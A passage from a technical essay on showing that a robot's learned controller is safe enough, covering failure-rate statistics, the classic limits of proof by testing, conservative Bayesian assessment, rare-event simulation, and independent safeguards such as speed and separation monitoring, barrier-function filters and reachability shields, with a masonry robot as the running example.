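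A software update can invalidate the evidence, because retraining can change what the controller does in any scene, including scenes the old version handled well for years. If the maker updates the model every three months, the fleet of 200 collects only 100,000 hours with each version. Even with no failures, those hours only support a claim that the dangerous failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 30 times the upper limit of PL d.

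A new site has a similar effect even if the software stays the same. A model that often fails to detect people under dust sheets may have no recorded failures on sites where nobody uses dust sheets. Salako and Muhammad (2026) accordingly limit their results in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment.

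### Success rates and dangerous failures

Robot makers more often publish success rates. Suppose the masonry robot's controller completes 99.9% of its one-minute cycles. At 60 cycles an hour it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. Most of these failures only delay the work. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 60 times the upper limit of PL d. To reach that limit with the same share of dangerous failures, the controller would have to complete 99.998% of its cycles.

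The claim that only one failure in 1,000 is dangerous also needs evidence. By the same rule of three, the maker would have to examine 3,000 failures and find none dangerous, which takes 50,000 hours at 0.06 failures an hour. But 50,000 hours without a dangerous failure would directly support a claim of 6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so counting the ordinary failures saves no time.

A robot's success rate can rise while its safety falls. For example, a retrained controller that carries blocks faster may complete more cycles but cause harder collisions when it fails.

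The comparison with PL d applies only if no independent safeguard can stop the arm.

Even a rate that meets PL d produces dangerous failures in a large fleet. A thousand robots each working 2,000 hours a year accumulate 2 million hours, so they have two dangerous failures a year at 10⁻⁶ per hour and 120 at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A failure injures somebody only if a person is within reach, but a maker who sells 1,000 such robots should plan for these failures.

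### How many trials robot researchers run

Published success rates usually come from very few trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot models, uses ten per task. With ten trials, the 95% confidence interval is about ±30 percentage points for a success rate near 50% and ±19 points near 90%. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. With 100 trials, the intervals narrow to ±10 and ±6 points.

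The simple formula behind such figures fails when every trial succeeds, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to help generate robot control policies, lists the Wilson intervals for ten trials:

| Successes in ten trials | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 8 | 49% to 94% |
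| 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

A robot that sets ten blocks out of ten may still fail on more than one block in four. About 3,000 cycles without a failure are needed to show a success rate of 99.9%, which is quite feasible because they take 50 hours. Showing that fewer than one cycle in a million is dangerous takes 3 million cycles.

Comparing two models also takes more trials than researchers often run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their training, calculates that 57 matched pairs of trials are needed to detect a difference of 20 points reliably. In a matched pair, both models start from the same scene, and only scenes where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. The review criticises several large evaluations for omitting confidence intervals. One of them, RoboArena, included thousands of trials at seven institutions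 but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per model.

The same review points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many different objects the robot is tested with, however many trials it makes with each. For example, a thousand carries with two kinds of block are evidence only about those two kinds.

Consecutive trials create a similar problem when each depends on what the earlier ones left behind. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial tasks, the robot does one job after another without anyone resetting the scene. The paper concludes that evaluators must either count each whole run as one observation or account for the dependence between jobs. If a masonry robot sets one block crooked, the next is harder to place, so 500 blocks in five walls may be closer to five observations than to 500.

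Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials needed. The tester checks the result after each trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough, using a threshold that allows for the repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this method to graded scores, which hold more information than success or failure. For a masonry robot, the score could include how close the block came to a person. These tests work well for comparing two controllers, but they don't reduce the number of trials enough for a laboratory to demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

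### The classic argument against proof by testing

Aircraft engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. At that limit, one computer on test would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 computers on test, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

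Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing errors could shorten the test. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed its first few bugs. Extending this trend, they found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

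*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

Testing finds frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a worse fault, and they see no way to rule this out except a long run without failure after the fix.

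Structural engineers can avoid long tests by loading a beam well beyond its normal load, because a beam that holds the larger load will also hold the smaller one. This method also works for a robot's arm, but not for its software, because a controller that recognises a mason in poor light may still overlook one in good light who is wearing a grey jacket.

Mathematical proof isn't enough either, because a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini note, and that description may differ from the real world. To prove a learned controller safe, engineers would first have to describe formally what a mason looks like.

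The argument applies less strongly to machinery than to aircraft. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is where PL e begins. PL d lies in the range they call moderate, and a maker with several thousand identical robots could demonstrate it within a year or so if the software stayed the same. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say the limit depends on how much testing people can do and what other evidence they have. They reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

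According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing for validating software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Starting from prior evidence

If testing alone would take too long, an assessor can combine the test results with what is already known about the design. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify a prior in such detail, yet the result depends heavily on the prior when the test produces no failures.

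Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% sure that the rate is below the design target". Many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the worst result that any of them can give, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

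In the simplest version, the assessor is sure with probability *θ* that the rate is at most *ε* and wants to show that it is below a higher limit, *p*. The least favourable prior puts the whole probability *θ* at exactly *ε*, so that a good robot is only just good. It puts the rest just above *p*, so that a bad robot is as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After *T* hours without a failure, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives approximately

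confidence = *θ*e^(−*εT*) / (*θ*e^(−*εT*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pT*))

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

For the masonry robot, suppose the design target is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the claim is 10⁻⁶.

| Prior confidence in the design target | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |
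| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no testing, so the result depends on whether the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues show the same effect for self-driving cars. To claim that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if prior confidence is 90% and 476 million if it is 10%. With this form of prior, no amount of failure-free evidence can support a claim stricter than the design target.

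They suggest that a strong prior could come from a relatively simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. A learned controller on its own has no comparable basis. If a maker's ten earlier models had all been successes, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give would make the next success about 92% likely. To count them as successes, the maker would have to know that each had a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷, and nobody has accumulated enough operating hours to find out.

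Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that when tests may be correlated and prior evidence is weak, further failure-free runs can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. A very long period without failures may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the system has stayed in easy conditions.

The method can also carry some evidence over to a new site or software version. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car must drive another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car must drive 170 million miles there, more than twice the distance needed in the first city, because the strong prior belief that the car meets its design target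 applied only to the first city.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. If an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. A masonry robot's record in a covered hall would count for even less after a move to an open site, since its maker could hardly claim that the new site is easier.

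### Staged release and near misses

Operation can supply evidence if people accept some uncertainty at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft type. Test flights may support a claim about the first six months of a small fleet, though not about the type's whole service life. Six months without a failure would then be evidence for the next six months and a larger fleet.

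Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a maker of masonry robots that wants a 90% chance of no dangerous failure in each stage can run the robots in that stage for only a ninth of the total hours they have already worked without one. After 100,000 failure-free hours, the next stage is about 11,000 hours, or 11 robots working for half a year. The masons who work beside the first robots face more uncertainty than those who come later, so the decision to start is partly about which risks are acceptable, as Littlewood and Strigini say of such cases.

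Near misses are much more common than injuries, so estimating their rate takes less time. If the fleet records 300 times in 100,000 hours that the safeguard had to stop a block moving towards a person, the rate is 0.003 per hour, give or take 11%. If the safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands, blocks would reach people about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. This calculation is valid only if the safeguard is no more likely to fail in scenes that confuse the controller than in others.

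A falling number of near misses is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Drivers may take over less often because they have come to trust the car. On a building site, the number of protective stops would also fall if dust made the scanner less sensitive.

### Searching for rare failures in simulation

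A simulator can easily simulate millions of hours of operation, but ordinary random simulation is inefficient for rare events. Estimating a small probability *q* with a typical relative error of 10% takes about 100/*q* runs. If one carry in a million is dangerous, the estimate takes about 100 million runs, nearly all of them without a dangerous event.

As a simple example, suppose the block's sideways error during a carry follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the block touches the mason if it strays more than 9.5 cm to the left. A table of the normal distribution gives the probability of contact on each carry as about one in a million. At one carry a minute, this is again 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A realistic simulator would vary hundreds of quantities, such as light, posture and load, so the probability could not be looked up in a table.

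Importance sampling makes dangerous cases common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Here the simulator draws errors centred on 9.5 cm to the left instead of zero, so about half the runs end in contact. Each contact is weighted by the likelihood of its error under the true distribution divided by its likelihood under the shifted one. An error of exactly 9.5 cm has a weight of 1/79,000, and one of 11.5 cm has a weight of about 1 in 9 million. Runs without contact count as zero. The average over all runs estimates the probability of contact, and about 540 runs give the accuracy that would otherwise take 100 million.

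This works so well because the engineer knew what caused the contacts. If half the real contacts came from some other cause, such as a swinging block, the shifted runs might never include one. The estimate would then be half the true value, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

Subset simulation needs less prior knowledge because it approaches the rare event in steps:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary carries and keep the 100 with the largest errors to the left. They lie beyond about 2.6 cm.
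2. Make small random changes to the conditions of these 100 carries. Accept changes according to how likely the new conditions are, and reject any that bring the error back below 2.6 cm. Continue until there are 1,000 carries beyond that threshold.
3. Keep the worst 100 of these, which lie beyond about 4.7 cm, and repeat.

The next thresholds are about 6.2, 7.4, 8.5 and 9.5 cm. Each threshold marks the worst tenth of runs from the step before, so the probability of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The procedure takes about 5,500 runs. Its typical error would be 23% if the runs were independent, but is larger in practice because each carry resembles the one it came from. The method can also miss a danger that gives no early warning, since a carry past a mason under a dust sheet may look perfect until contact.

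Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely ways a robot could fail. A search program, often trained by trial and error, controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as the mason's steps, the delay of the camera image and the weight of the block. It earns a reward when the block hits the mason and loses points for each improbable disturbance, so over many attempts it learns to cause accidents with ordinary events. For example, it might find that the block hits the mason when the mason steps back for the trowel while the arm is turning and the image is 200 milliseconds late. Engineers can then fix that case. The search does not measure the total probability of an accident, and finding no accidents is only weak evidence that the robot is safe.

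Errors in the simulator affect the estimates from all three methods. In the example, if the real standard deviation is 2.2 cm instead of 2 cm, the true probability is 7.9 in a million, nearly eight times the estimate. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. A few hundred real carries would be enough to measure the standard deviation to within 10%, but they couldn't confirm that errors of 9.5 cm are as rare as a normal distribution implies, because none of those carries is likely to have an error close to 9.5 cm.

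Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that methods such as importance sampling typically need a validated simulator or similarly detailed information. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the check that decides whether each result was correct. If the masonry robot's oracle registers contact with the block but not with the gripper, it will pass carries in which the gripper crushes a worker's hand.

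Real trials therefore remain necessary. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to compute confidence intervals for real-world performance that are valid for any finite number of real trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard method of this kind, gives an interval of about ±14 percentage points with 100 trials, so researchers want to supplement real trials with simulation, even when it is imperfect.

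### Testing a failure predictor

Another model can monitor the controller and predict when it is about to fail, so that the robot can stop in time. This model gives each moment a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which engineers often set by conformal prediction. For example, they record the highest score in each of 99 successful carries, sort these scores from low to high, and set the threshold just above the 95th. On average, at most 5% of future successful carries will then trigger a false alarm, as long as conditions stay the same.

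This guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. The engineers need examples of failures to estimate how many the predictor misses, and dangerous failures are rare.

Salako and Muhammad describe how to score a similar monitor, which allows or blocks the planned movements of a self-driving car. If the monitor allows a movement, later recordings usually show whether that was right. If it blocks one, the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened from the recorded data, so the answer depends partly on the model used. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor blocks two safe movements and allows two dangerous ones.

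A monitor that makes 99.99% of its decisions correctly may still miss dangers often. With two missed dangers in 50,000 movements, the 95% upper bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per decision, so a monitor that decides once a second could miss one danger about every two hours. The result also depends on how many of the 50,000 movements were dangerous. If only 20 were, the monitor missed 10% of them, with a 95% interval from 3% to 30%.

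The log must also record which kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who knows only the total number of errors can reach a far too optimistic conclusion while trying to be cautious. When they distinguished needless interventions from missed dangers and allowed that either kind might be impossible, no amount of failure-free operation after a single error could restore 95% confidence. Confidence could be restored if the assessor had evidence that neither kind of error could be rarer than some small minimum rate, but this could take about 1,000 times as many failure-free decisions as an analysis that ignored the difference would require.

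## Safeguards that do not trust the learned controller

Testing alone would take years to show that the masonry robot's learned controller rarely makes a dangerous error, and it would have to start again after every update. Engineers therefore assume that the controller will make such errors and place a second, simpler channel between it and the motors. This channel, called a runtime monitor, safety filter or shield, passes on each motion the controller proposes, limits it or stops the robot.

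### Moving the proof to a simpler channel

In the masonry robot, the learned controller might run on a graphics processor and send 50 commands a second. The second channel is a safety controller, which runs a short hand-written program on certified hardware and reads a laser scanner and the position sensors in the joints. If someone comes too close or the arm moves too fast, the safety controller brakes the arm and cuts the power, regardless of what the learned controller is commanding or why.

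With a separate stop, the maker can base the safety proof on the stop's failure rate, calculated from component data, and a rough upper limit on the controller's error rate. In an earlier example, the controller made 6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour. If the stop fails once in 1,000 demands, an error goes unchecked 6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, or about once in 1,900 years of continuous running. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole robot would take 50 million failure-free hours. The maker can also retrain the model without repeating the proof, provided the stop can handle the worst motion the motors can produce.

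The multiplication is valid only if the two channels fail independently. If one dangerous error in 100 happens because cement dust has blocked both the camera and the scanner, the rate of unchecked errors rises to 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 11 times the first figure. The safety controller therefore needs its own sensors and processor, and the learned controller must have no way to change its settings. Ding and colleagues apply this rule strictly. Their humanoid has an additional obstacle stop that uses a laser sensor on the robot. The stop may prevent some collisions, but they leave it out of the safety argument because they have not established its independence or performance level.

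A safeguard that is independent of the learned controller can still fail if its sensors miss a nearby mason or if stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be for a robot that has to balance. The robot also has to stop before the block it is carrying reaches the mason, which engineers can check by calculation.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before a person can touch it. The safety controller compares the measured distance between them with a protective separation distance, *S*. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a study of combined safeguards, describes *S* as the shortest distance allowed between any person and any hazardous moving part. For the masonry robot, the nearest such part is often a corner of the block, so measuring from the gripper would overestimate the distance.

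The formula adds up everything that can shrink the gap:

*S* = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

Suppose the robot moves towards the mason at 1.0 m/s and the mason walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the standard value when nobody measures the person's speed. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react. It then takes 0.3 seconds to stop without a load, or 0.5 seconds when carrying a block.

| Term | What it covers | Empty | With block |
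|---|---|---|---|
| *S*_h | The person's walk until the robot is at rest | 0.80 m | 1.12 m |
| *S*_r | The robot's travel before it brakes | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| *S*_s | The robot's travel while it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
| Sum | Distance before allowances | 1.15 m | 1.57 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can get past the sensor before it reacts | depends on the sensor | depends on the sensor |
| *Z*_d, *Z*_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | depends on the sensors | depends on the sensors |

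A robot that brakes evenly averages half its initial speed, so its braking distance is half that speed times the stopping time. The load adds 42 cm, of which 32 cm is the extra distance the mason walks while the robot is stopping.

The separation distance must allow for the mason's outstretched arm, which may reach 85 cm beyond the legs that a shin-height scanner detects. Adding another 10 cm for measurement error brings the distance for the loaded robot to about 2.5 m. With this setting, the robot would stay stopped almost all the time if a mason worked within the robot's reach.

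The robot needs less separation from a person when it moves more slowly. If the loaded arm always brakes at 2 m/s², the required separation before allowances falls from 1.57 m at 1.0 m/s to 0.88 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.59 m at 0.25 m/s. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) uses the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed at which the robot may approach the person at their current distance.

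*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, calculates a much smaller separation distance of 23.6 cm, before allowances for the sensor, for a UR10e collaborative arm moving at 5 m/s. This distance is too short. The calculation includes only 5 cm for braking, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in the assumed 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm. The assumed reaction time of four milliseconds also covers only two cycles of the robot's controller, which leaves no time for a sensor to detect anyone.

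### The ISO 13855 formula and the response time

ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safeguards, has a shorter formula:

*S* = *KT* + *C*

*K* is the person's approach speed, *T* the time from detection to standstill, and *C* the allowance for reaching past the safeguard. According to Ding and colleagues, *K* is 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm. For a light curtain that detects objects at least *d* millimetres thick, *C* is 8(*d* − 14) mm. If *d* is 30 mm and *T* is 0.7 seconds for the loaded robot, the curtain has to stand 1.25 m from the hazard.

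This formula covers only the person's movement, which is enough for a stationary press. Ding and colleagues point out that when the hazard can also move towards the curtain, the designer must add the distance the robot travels towards it. The loaded arm adds 45 cm. A mason who reaches for the block at 2 m/s instead of walking towards it adds another 28 cm.

*T* has to include every stage of the stop. Ding and colleagues list the stages for their humanoid, which receives its stop command by radio:

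| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms |
| The safety controller completes a cycle | 15 to 40 ms |
| The radio link carries the command | usually 30 to 39 ms, at most 192 ms |
| The robot receives the command | 5 to 20 ms |
| The robot comes to rest | 0.3 to 1.0 s |

The reported worst-case stopping time of about 1.1 seconds assumes the radio link's usual delay. But the robot treats the link as lost only after 192 ms, which raises the total to 1.27 seconds, and a person walking covers another 24 cm in the extra time. In 12 trials in which the link was deliberately broken, the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to stop, so a light curtain positioned for 1.1 seconds would have been too close for the slowest stops.

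### When the software has the wrong load

With the same braking force, stopping time is proportional to the moving mass. If the masonry robot's arm has an effective mass of 30 kg and stops in 0.3 seconds when empty, it needs 0.47 seconds with the 17 kg block and 0.55 seconds with the 25 kg block. If the software mistakes the heavier block for the lighter one, the separation distance is about 17 cm too short.

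The simplest remedy is to plan every stop for 25 kg. The robot then keeps slightly more distance than it needs when it carries the lighter block, which adds some time but endangers nobody.

Collision detection is harder to protect in this way. Many arms detect contact by comparing the measured force with the force predicted from the load. Suppose the arm stops when the difference reaches 100 N. If the load is estimated at 17 kg but weighs 25 kg, the measured downward force is already 78 N too high. When the block comes down on the mason's hand, the hand pushes up, and the first 78 N only cancels this error. The arm therefore stops when the force on the hand reaches 178 N instead of 100 N, which is above the limit of 140 N for a clamped hand.

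The opposite mistake makes the arm less sensitive to contact from above, for example when it lifts the lighter block against a mason leaning over it. No single assumed weight is safe for collision detection, so the robot has to use the weight its wrist sensor measures after each pick-up. If the safety controller relies on that weight, the measurement becomes part of the safety function and needs a performance level too.

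### Limits on speed, position and force

The safety controller can also restrict the arm when nobody is near. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The 2025 edition includes a function that continuously monitors the speed of the robot's parts. It also defines software limits on where the robot may move, and dynamic limits that can change during operation. The masonry robot could use a dynamic limit to keep the block below knee height whenever the mason is on the same side of the wall.

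These functions enforce the limits in the risk assessment regardless of what the learned controller commands. If it commands a carry at 1.5 m/s, the speed monitor stops the arm soon after it passes the permitted speed. Because the arm overshoots a little, the designer sets the threshold below the speed that would be dangerous.

The 2025 edition also adds limits on stopping time and stopping distance, which Hartmann and colleagues list among the functions missing from the old edition. A robot can satisfy such a limit by moving more slowly when it takes longer to stop. With a stopping-time limit of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the loaded masonry robot could move at no more than 0.6 m/s, and a separation distance of 1.15 m plus allowances would still be enough. The function needs the correct load to determine how hard the arm can brake.

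A force limit triggers a stop when the arm pushes harder than allowed. It does little to lower the peak force of a blow, so its main use is to keep the arm from continuing to press on a trapped hand.

The arm has to hold its position when the power fails. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition explicitly requires this and addresses the dangers of gravity and stored energy. A common solution is a brake that electricity holds open and a spring closes when the power is lost. The masonry robot's spring-closed jaws hold the block in the same way.

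People who set up or repair the robot sometimes have to stand closer than the separation distance while it moves. They carry an enabling device, usually a three-position switch that allows the arm to move only while they hold it in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. The device protects the person holding it but does little for a colleague on the other side of a wall.

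### Control barrier functions

The functions described so far mostly stop the robot or cap its speed. Researchers have also developed filters that correct unsafe commands. One widely used method, the control barrier function, is quick to compute and changes the command as little as possible, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which applies it to vision-language-action models.

The engineer first describes the safe region with a function *h* that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. *ProbeAct* (2026), a method for helping such models recover from failures, uses a sphere that the robot has to stay out of:

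*h*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *c*‖² − *r*²

For the masonry robot, *x* would be the position of the block, *c* the position of the mason and *r* the distance to keep, say 0.5 m. The filter then limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The block may approach quickly when it is far from the mason and *h* is large, but it may not approach at all at the edge of the sphere, where *h* is zero. The constant *α* determines how early the slowdown begins.

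At each step, the filter checks whether the proposed velocity *v* meets the condition, which for a mason standing still reads 2(*x* − *c*)·*v* ≥ −*αh*. If it does, the command passes unchanged. If not, the filter adds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition:

*v*_safe = *v* + *λ*(*x* − *c*), where *λ* = (−*αh* − 2(*x* − *c*)·*v*) / (2‖*x* − *c*‖²)

The correction points directly away from the mason, so it reduces the approach speed without changing sideways motion. Suppose the learned controller commands 1.0 m/s directly towards the mason and *α* is 2 per second. The filter leaves this speed unchanged at a distance of 1.5 m, but cuts it to 0.75 m/s at 1.0 m, 0.18 m/s at 0.6 m and zero at 0.5 m.

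The guarantee holds only if the arm can follow the corrected command. With *α* at 6 per second, the arm may keep its full speed until it is 0.69 m from the mason, which leaves 19 cm to the edge of the sphere. The empty arm stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 seconds, over 15 cm. With a block, the arm needs 25 cm to stop and overshoots into the sphere by about 6 cm, even though the filter has corrected every command. A better barrier function would account for the braking distance with the current load.

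The condition is stricter when the mason is walking. If he reaches the edge of the sphere at 1.6 m/s, the block has to move back at 1.6 m/s to keep its distance, which may be impossible with a pallet behind it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a problem that occurs once the load touches something. The forces on a block change abruptly when it meets the mortar and again when it starts to slide, so one smooth barrier function may not remain valid throughout. The masonry robot would need different functions for carrying and setting a block, and a reliable way to tell which one applies.

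In papers on filters, "safety" does not always refer to people. *ProbeAct* places its spheres where the robot has repeatedly failed at a task, and it switches the filter off while the robot grips and carries an object. This is reasonable for retrying a failed grasp, but it would leave the mason unprotected while the robot carried a block.

### Reachability shields

A reachability shield releases a motion only if a verified stop is still available afterwards. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes the procedure, which the shield repeats in every control cycle:

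1. Turn the learned controller's command into a short piece of intended motion.
2. Add a braking manoeuvre along the same path, so that the combined motion ends at standstill.
3. Calculate every place that any part of the robot could occupy during this motion, allowing for errors in following the path.
4. Calculate every place that any part of the person's body could reach in the same time, allowing for measurement error, delay and a maximum speed of 1.6 m/s.
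5. If the two sets of places don't overlap while the robot is moving, release the intended motion. If they do, carry out the braking manoeuvre from the last cycle that passed the check.

The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. The shield releases a motion only after verifying a stop that begins where the motion ends. If the next check fails, the robot uses that stop. The robot therefore never enters a state without a verified way to stop, whatever the learned controller commands.

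The proof depends on assumptions about the robot and the person. The framework assumes that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, a figure from ISO 13855. The same standard uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand, so a mason's hand grabbing at a slipping block could move faster than the shield allows for. The calculation must also include the block as part of the robot's shape, and the arm must be able to perform the braking manoeuvre while holding that block.

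Another version of the shield lets the two sets overlap if the robot's energy at that moment is too low for contact to harm the person. The shield then checks whether the contact could clamp the person, and if so applies a stricter limit.

### Experiments and lost working time

To estimate how much of a robot arm's work different safeguards prevent, the same framework's developers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stopped arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path with each safeguard.

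| Safeguard | Share of the unprotected robot's path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop while anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Shield that prevents any contact with a moving robot | 59.2% |
| Shield that permits low-energy contact | 92.6% |

On a real arm with a person working beside it, the two shields reached 55.9% and 93.7%. The improvement from 6.8% to 59.2% comes from replacing a fixed zone with distances calculated for the robot's actual motion, which should also help the masonry robot. The gain from permitting contact would largely disappear, because the masonry arm has an effective mass of 55 kg with its heavier block, against about 4.3 kg for the test arm in the collision tests. At the same energy, the masonry arm may move only 28% as fast. It also takes longer to stop when loaded, so even 59% could be optimistic for a mason working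 right beside it.

These shields located the person with a motion-tracking system, which few building sites would have. *Human-Aware Safe Robot Control and Monitoring System* (2024) took a simpler approach on a simulated residential building site. A mobile robot with depth cameras on all sides stopped, slowed or continued at full speed depending on its distance from the nearest worker. The prototype showed that the approach is feasible, but using it on a real site would also require evidence of how often the cameras miss someone.

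Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, put a no-contact or low-energy shield around learned controllers on a real arm. In one task, the robot sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table. In another, it took blocks from a person's hand, and in a third, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Without the shield, the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average, and every run had at least one violation. With the shield, none of the 120 runs had a violation, and the robot completed 80% of its tasks, compared with 79% without it.

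An unsafe state here means that the robot can no longer guarantee a stop or a gentle enough contact, so 56% is not a collision rate. The 120 clean runs alone show only that fewer than about one run in 40 is unsafe. The shield's mathematical argument is stronger evidence, provided its assumptions hold.

In the same experiments, the robot succeeded at the sorting task 80% of the time with the shield but only 43% with a control barrier function. The barrier function pushed the arm sideways, away from the person, into positions that were rare or absent in the learned controller's training. The shield only slowed the arm along its intended path. Römer and colleagues also gave the controller no information about the arm's speed, so that slowing down would not itself create an unfamiliar input. Even a correction that moves the arm a short distance can evidently disrupt a learned controller, so engineers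 should test the safeguard and the controller together.

Filters that work without precise measurements of people and obstacles have done much worse. *CarryOn* (2026) tested vision-language-action models on simulated tasks in which the arm had to avoid obstacles and hands. One model trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still broke a safety rule in 52.6% of episodes. Another broke one in 42.0% of episodes with an existing filter and in 17.2% with the paper's own. It completed the task without a violation in only 14.8%. A filter that allows a violation in about one episode in six may give the robot's surroundings some protection, but it falls far short of a safety function.

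A learned model can also reduce slowdowns without becoming part of the safeguard. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that packed small boxes and slowed in steps as a person came closer. When the robot chose its next box at random, it averaged 60% of its normal speed and took 24.7 seconds per task. The researchers then trained a model on 90 minutes of recordings to predict which choice would slow the robot least. With the model, the average speed rose to 74% of normal and the time per task fell to 18.6 seconds.

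The safety function stayed the same throughout, so a wrong prediction could only cause delay. Choosing the box furthest from the person's current position hardly helped, because the person soon moved on. The masonry robot could use the same kind of prediction to choose which end of the wall to build next. The method works best when people repeat the same operations. In the experiment, the operator pressed a button to announce each new operation, but a mason holding a trowel might not keep doing that.

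### Sensing errors, bypassing and dropped loads

Critics point out that a filter's performance is limited by the accuracy of its information about the world. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) supports this criticism. Filters that received exact obstacle positions completed more tasks than filters that inferred them from images, with similar or fewer collisions. An error in the robot model has a similar effect. For example, a safety controller that assumes a 17 kg block plans too short a stop when the block is heavier.

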